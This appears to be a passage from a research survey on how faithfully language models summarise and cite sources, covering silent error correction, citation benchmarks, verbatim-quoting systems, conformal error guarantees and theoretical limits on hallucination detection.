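Models can also be unfaithful to a text by correcting its errors from what they learned in training. If a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, a teacher who asks for a summary needs to see the mistake. In a study presented in March 2026, Li and colleagues planted wrong names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them. They counted a silent correction whenever the summary contained the original name but not the planted one.

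They planted some errors by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a name and picking the word closest to the result. For others, they asked a language model for a plausible substitute, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. The table shows what happened to the planted errors in summaries by GPT-4.1.

| Outcome | Names replaced using random noise | Names replaced by a language model |
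|---|---|---|
| Summary contains only the wrong name | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| Summary contains only the original name | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Summary contains both names | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Summary contains neither name | 82.2% | 78.6% |

The correction rates of 5.9 and 2.5 per cent look low mainly because the summaries left out most of the names. Among the names that left some trace, GPT-4.1 silently corrected about a third of the errors made with random noise and about an eighth of the plausible ones. The rate for plausible errors is probably a better guide to real documents, because the noise method replaces even a long name with a single word, which may look like a typing error.

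Models are more likely to include names in a summary, and more likely to correct them, when the names are central to the text. GPT-4o's correction rate for these central names was 20.5 per cent with the noise method and 7.0 per cent with plausible substitutes. In most comparisons, larger models corrected more than smaller ones from the same family, presumably because they knew more of the right answers, so a model could become less faithful as it gains knowledge.

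Sometimes the summary contained both names, as in "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain in the world". This at least lets the reader see that something is wrong, but a good summary would show which claim came from the source.

Li and colleagues roughly halved the rate of silent corrections by telling the models to use only the given text. Without this instruction, the prompt only asked for a summary, and some users would welcome a correction. The study covered only older models (OpenAI's GPT-4 and early reasoning series, and Meta's Llama 3 series), so its rates may not apply to current models.

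### Summaries passed from one writer to the next

People distort texts too, especially when they work from someone else's summary. In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models in chains of five summaries. Each writer saw only the previous summary and had to write a new one in 50 to 60 words. In the human chains, a different person wrote each summary, while in the model chains the same model wrote all five.

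An automatic scorer estimated how likely the original text was to support the summaries. The average was 46 per cent for the human chains and between 66 and 82 per cent for the five AI systems, which included Llama 3 8B and Gemma. The human chains also changed more in meaning from one step to the next. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which states that the model chains drifted most.

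These results suggest that people, like language models, make errors when they summarise repeatedly. The results are only weak evidence that models do better than people, because a language model scored the summaries and no human checked its judgements. The scoring model may also have favoured summaries that kept the original wording.

The study also tested pairs of one person and one model. The scorer rated the result at 82 per cent when the person summarised the model's summary and 80 per cent when the model summarised the person's. Acharjee and colleagues suggest that people and models complement each other. But these pairs had only two steps, compared with five in the other chains, so errors had less chance to build up.

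### Real sources that do not support the claim

In all of these experiments, the model receives its source. A model with a search tool has to find its own, and it may cite a source that doesn't exist or one that doesn't support the claim.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures both problems. The test has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, academic research and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions after each. Except in programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then looks for the source and, where possible, reads the full text. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and said that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

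These are the percentages of claims that failed each check in answers to the research questions:

| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, the models rarely cited a source that didn't exist, but at least 45 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims and 22 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's cited a real source that did not support them. These minimums assume that every claim citing a nonexistent source also failed the check for support. A working link is therefore poor evidence that a claim is faithful to its source.

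These failures may often have occurred because the models lacked the full text of a source, rather than because they misread it. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They may have cited a paper after seeing only its abstract or a few lines in the search results, and filled in the details themselves. Supplying the full text in the context window might prevent such errors.

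Across all four subjects, web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. But Claude Opus 4.5 made more errors with search in programming (29.0 per cent of answers, up from 25.7), and GPT-5.2 Thinking made slightly more in law. The project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives about 30 per cent for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2. These models are from 2025, and search may affect newer ones differently.

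The questions were deliberately hard. Half of those about research, for example, came from papers with 30 or fewer citations. The judge also made mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on whether the source supported the claim 88 per cent of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. That gap is too small to explain failure rates of 30 to 50 per cent.

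Errors also carried over within a conversation, as they did between edits in DELEGATE-52. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. By then, the first answer was part of the prompt, so the model could repeat its own mistake while being faithful to the text it was given.

### What tests and theorems can each establish

A low error rate in a test doesn't guarantee that a model will always be faithful. Suppose a model summarises 300 randomly chosen reports without a single error. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so we can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But this holds only for reports like those in the test, not for longer reports or for one that an attacker has written to cause an error. Only a proof can cover every possible input.

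A failure in a test also does not prove that a model is incapable of the task. Li and colleagues prevented about half of the silent corrections with an instruction, without changing the models' weights. Even a failure that persists under every prompt shows only what one model does, whereas an impossibility theorem can rule out success for a whole class of models, including ones that nobody has built yet.

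A single successful test, however, can disprove a claim of impossibility. Lee and colleagues' best method preserved the original judgement for about 80 per cent of the filings, so summaries of that length have to change the judgement for at most about 20 per cent. Some of those changes may be unavoidable. But information theory doesn't predict which facts a model will omit, and only an experiment showed that caveats were overrepresented among the omissions.

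## What can be guaranteed when an answer must rest on a given source?

Tests can't guarantee that a language model will quote the next document correctly, but it is easy to write a program that copies text without error. Combining the model with such a program therefore allows guarantees that the model alone does not. Some of these guarantees hold for every document, while others hold only on average and only for documents similar to those the designers used to set up the system.

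### Letting software do the copying

In this invented example, an engineer's report contains two sentences about lorries:

1. "The temporary bridge is safe for lorries."
2. "The main bridge is safe for lorries if the council replaces the north bearings by June."

Suppose someone asks whether lorries can use the main bridge. A program numbers the sentences in the source and passes them to the model. The model outputs the number 2, and the program pastes in sentence 2 from the original file. Because the model never writes out the sentence, it can't jump to the wrong part of the text or drop a word while copying.

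Another method, constrained decoding, has the model write the quotation but allows only tokens that continue a passage in the source. If "bridge" is the only word that follows "The main" in the source, the model has to write "bridge" there. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) notes that this guarantees a word-for-word quotation, whereas models that are only told to quote exactly often change a few tokens. A system can also let the model write freely, then search the source for each quotation and discard any it doesn't find.

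All three methods guarantee that the quoted words appear in the source, however bad the model is. The answer can still mislead:

| Error | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Wrong passage | "The temporary bridge is safe for lorries." |
| Misleading cut | "The main bridge is safe for lorries" |
| False framing | The council has now met the engineer's condition: "The main bridge is safe for lorries if the council replaces the north bearings by June." |

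Inserting only whole sentences would prevent this cut, but it could still leave out a qualification in the next sentence. The program can rule out false framing by not letting the model add words of its own.

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, describe a system of this kind, which answers questions about research papers only with text copied from them. They call it "hallucination-free", but choosing the right text to quote proved difficult. They tested several models on 100 pairs of a question and a retrieved passage, and annotators had found nothing relevant in 53 of the passages. One version of the model Mistral Small quoted nothing from only 35 passages, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. The best model, a small one trained for the task, quoted more sparingly. About 65 per cent of the words it selected were ones the annotators had also selected,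 but it found only 45 per cent of the annotators' words. Some of the disagreement may come from the annotation, which Recski and colleagues did themselves and describe as subjective.

Many systems let the model state a claim in its own words and attach a quotation as evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 medical questions, each with sections of official US guidelines in the prompt. A program checked the quotations, allowing small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. For claims that the quotation supported only in part, the judge also looked for the missing evidence in the rest of the guideline sections. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of each model's claims:

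| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported by the quotation or the rest of the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, yet most of its claims went beyond them. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the attached quotation gave no starting date. Usually the extra detail was elsewhere in the guidelines, so the claim was faithful but its evidence was incomplete. However, the judge found no support for about 30 of the added details. Of the model's 658 claims, 40 were stronger than the quotation, an error that includes turning "should" into "must". Asking for quotations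 that cover every point of a claim reduced the problem for most models but didn't eliminate it.

Conventional software is also better than a model at checking whether a quotation is genuine. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice legal citations that give the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught only 55.5 per cent of them. Most of the citations came with a quotation, and in 92 per cent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so a simple text search would have found the error.

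### Putting a limit on the error rate

A summary made of copied sentences can still leave out the important ones. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often this happens. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use it to choose which sentences to keep. Suppose a designer wants at least 90 per cent of summaries to contain every important sentence. The designer first needs a calibration set, for example 100 documents in which experts have marked the important sentences. The method then works as follows:

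1. A model gives every sentence in the 100 documents a score for importance.
2. For each document, the program records the lowest score of any important sentence. If a document's important sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, it records 0.4, the highest cut-off that would keep all three.
3. The program sorts the 100 recorded scores from highest to lowest and takes the 91st as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.25.
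4. From each new document, the program keeps every sentence that scores at least 0.25.

The lowest score among a new document's important sentences is unknown. If the document is of the same kind as the other 100, this score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a combined ranking. The summary omits an important sentence only if this score is below the threshold, which happens in the last 10 places. The chance of an omission is therefore 10/101, or 9.9 per cent. With the 90th score as the threshold, the chance would have been 11/101, just over the limit.

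The guarantee holds even if the model scores sentences badly. In that case, some important sentences will have low scores, so the threshold will be low, and the summaries will be long and save the reader less time.

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on company earnings calls, customer-service conversations, news, scientific papers and consultations with doctors, using 100 calibration documents for each dataset. Over 400 random splits of the earnings calls into calibration and test documents, the average success rate almost exactly matched the theorem's prediction. But the summaries were long. With a looser target of keeping at least 80 per cent of the important sentences in at least 80 per cent of documents, the best scoring model removed only 37 per cent of the sentences in the earnings calls. An average call had about 46 sentences, and the summary kept 29, although experts had marked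 only about five as important.

A model can rewrite the extract to make it shorter and smoother, but the guarantee then no longer applies, because the model may drop or change something. Rewritten extracts of the earnings calls met the target less often than the extracts themselves, but still did much better than summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote directly from the calls. GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep a given share of the important information, and only 55 to 70 per cent of its summaries did so, against a target of 80 per cent.

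*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes using the same approach to remove unsupported claims from an answer. A program splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and a model scores how likely each one is to be correct. The program records the highest score of any false claim in each answer, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and again uses the 91st of 100 as the threshold. It then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold. With a 10 per cent error allowance, at least 90 per cent of the edited answers should contain no false claims. The guarantee covers fidelity to a source if labellers mark whether the source supports each calibration claim, instead of whether the claim is true.

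### What a conformal guarantee leaves open

A conformal guarantee holds only on average over documents. If a tenth of a law firm's contracts are very long, a system could fail on all of them and still meet a 90 per cent target by succeeding on the rest. Like a test result, the guarantee doesn't cover documents written to defeat the system.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when new answers differ from the calibration answers. They gave models reference texts with questions about people's lives, mathematics and general knowledge, then filtered the answers. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the new answers from a different model, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most severely in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims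 with plausible false ones.

Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but it made the threshold so strict that many more answers were empty. An empty answer counts as a success because, like an abstention, it contains no false claims.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals with medical summaries that a model has written in its own words. It avoids empty answers by flagging doubtful sentences for a clinician instead of deleting them. It sets a 15 per cent limit on the chance that a summary contains an unflagged unsupported sentence. With 350 calibration documents, the rule allows at most 51 of them to contain such a sentence, because (51 + 1)/351 is just under 0.15. On five kinds of document, including hospital notes and X-ray reports, between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent of new summaries had an unflagged unsupported sentence. The system flagged 8 to 24 per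 cent of all sentences and caught 83 to 95 per cent of the unsupported ones.

Omissions were much harder to control. The system also highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, and it highlights enough of them to miss no more than 15 per cent of true omissions on average. For three of the five kinds of document, which were longer and had shorter summaries relative to their length, this meant highlighting 62 to 72 per cent of the source, so a clinician who read all the highlighted text would save little time.

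In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's help. Without it, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions. With it, they or the system found 79.0 per cent, and the average review still took about 11 minutes. The share that the clinicians found themselves rose only to 60.3 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

These guarantees depend on who decides what counts as an error. GPT-5 labelled the calibration documents, so the guarantees apply to what GPT-5 would label an error or an omission. When Bedi and colleagues checked the system against two clinicians' judgements instead, they found that it had flagged 88 per cent of the unsupported sentences. In summaries of doctor-patient conversations, however, it missed 6.7 per cent of the omissions according to one clinician and 21.0 per cent according to the other. A hospital could calibrate the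 system with its own clinicians' labels, but it would still have to choose whose judgement of what is important to follow.

### Checking one claim at a time

A system can also build a summary from claims that it has already tied to the source. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes one that summarises several news articles together. A model breaks each article into short claims and copies out the words that support each one. A program looks for these words in the article and drops the claim if it can't find a close enough match. Other components group equivalent claims from different articles and choose which groups to include. The model then writes the summary and ends each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. The program drops any sentence without valid labels. Finally, another model checks whether the cited passages support every part of each sentence. The system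 tries to repair sentences that fail and deletes those it can't repair.

Every sentence in the finished summary can therefore be traced to a real passage in an article. Guan calls this an invariant because it holds however badly the models perform. The invariant doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. A model might misread the passage, replace "she" with the wrong person's name, or treat "30 killed" and "47 killed" as the same claim, and the final check might miss the mistake.

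Human judges found 89 per cent of the claims in these summaries fully supported, compared with 68 per cent when the same model wrote summaries directly and cited whole passages. Checking a claim took them 9 seconds instead of 31, mostly because the citations were more precise. The system takes 65 seconds longer per summary, so it saves time overall once a reader checks three claims. It costs about eight times as much to run.

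Guan also tested a version that wrote the summary first and then looked for supporting passages. Its citations were nearly as accurate (79 per cent against 84 per cent), but it found no adequate source for 11 per cent of its sentences. Tying claims to passages before writing therefore mainly ensures that every sentence has a source a reader can check.

Splitting articles into claims also helps when the articles disagree. On a set of news stories with known conflicts, Guan's system reported both sides and correctly attributed them in 61 per cent of cases. The model on its own did so in 18 per cent and usually gave a single figure. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) instead describes a system that compares what the sources say about each claim and removes unreliable sources before it writes the final summary. Jiang, Feng and Mehta prove that a source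 does best under this system by reporting honestly. This may make the summary truer, but it doesn't guarantee fidelity, and the summary may leave out what the removed sources said.

When a sentence has no support in the source, most checkers report only that. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, argue that a checker should also point to the part of the source that the sentence probably came from. If a summary names the mayor as the person who announced a climate plan, for example, a link to the source sentence naming the prime minister lets the reader see and correct the mistake. For long documents, such links reduced the time people needed to judge fidelity by 30 per cent. In a sample of unfaithful sentences, 11 per cent contradicted the source and 36 per cent closely resembled something in it. But finding the right source sentences is error-prone, and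 the best model's selections matched the annotators' only moderately well.

Claim-by-claim checking can reduce errors a great deal, but without calibration it can't guarantee a limit on how many remain. If a summariser gets 6 per cent of its sentences wrong and a checker catches 69 per cent of those errors, as the best one in Ding and colleagues' study did, just under 2 per cent of all the sentences contain errors the checker missed. Conformal methods can set a limit on such misses. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), for example, sets a limit on how often unsupported citations get past a checker.

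### What a checker can learn from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a program could learn to detect errors. They use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, in which an adversary picks a secret language from a known list of languages and reveals its strings one at a time. Here the language stands for all true statements. The detector can check whether the model under test can produce any given string, and after each example it must guess whether the model can produce anything outside the language. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

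They prove that such a detector exists for a list of languages exactly when some algorithm can identify the secret language from the same examples. Gold and Angluin had shown that no algorithm can do this for most lists.

One direction of the proof is simple, because anyone who has identified the language can compare the model's output with it. For the other direction, Karbasi and colleagues use the detector to find the language. They run the detector on each language on the list as if that language were a model's output. A language that contains a false statement will eventually fail this test, and one that lacks a true statement will fail a second test when that statement appears. Eventually, the first language on the list that passes both tests is the right one.

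In the game with numbered tickets, the adversary's strategy for preventing breadth also prevents reliable error detection. Suppose the model under test can name every ticket, so it makes errors only if one ticket is void. If the adversary holds back a ticket for long enough, the detector must report an error. The adversary then reveals that ticket and holds back another, repeating this forever. Every ticket turns out to be valid, so the model was never wrong, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

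Labelled errors remove the obstacle for every list. If the adversary must also show the void tickets, labelled as void, the detector can report an error whenever the model can name a void ticket already shown. If the model can name any void ticket, that ticket will eventually be shown, and the detector will be right from then on.

The theorem is about truth and about models that receive no prompt. It doesn't apply to a checker with access to the source, and a program that searches for a quotation needs no examples. Judging a paraphrase is closer to the theorem's setting, because the checker has to learn which restatements are acceptable. Practical systems already use labelled errors for this. For instance, CARE's calibration documents include sentences marked as unsupported. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, and their theorem doesn't limit how long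 it may take to stop making mistakes. Conformal methods can work with 100 documents because they allow a fixed rate of error.

### Does a system's guarantee count?

One objection to all these methods is that they don't make the language model itself faithful. The software copies the text, but the model can still pick the wrong passage or overstate a claim. Anyone who uses the model without the software loses the guarantee.

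But people always use a model through software. Even in an ordinary chatbot, a program chooses the tokens, and constrained decoding only changes how it chooses them. Most people who want a contract quoted correctly also don't care which component copies the text.

The distinction does matter for the theorems, because a proof that a certain kind of transformer loses count in a long run of identical letters doesn't apply to a system that copies with conventional software. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers such a system, but it doesn't rule out copying.

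How well a guarantee survives a change of model depends on the method that provides it. When Guan replaced the original model with Llama 3.1 70B, the share of supporting quotations that the program could find in the articles fell from 97 to about 90 per cent. The program dropped the claims it couldn't match, so every remaining sentence still led to a real passage. A conformal threshold's guarantee doesn't carry over to a new model, so the designers have to calibrate the threshold again.

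The objection is strongest when the software handles only a small part of the task. A text file with a search function can reproduce a source exactly without a language model. People use a model to select what is relevant and explain it briefly, and software can't guarantee that it will do either well. The software's guarantee covers most of the task when someone needs the exact wording of a contract clause, but only the quotations when they need a paragraph explaining the contract. The explanation itself has at best a statistical guarantee.
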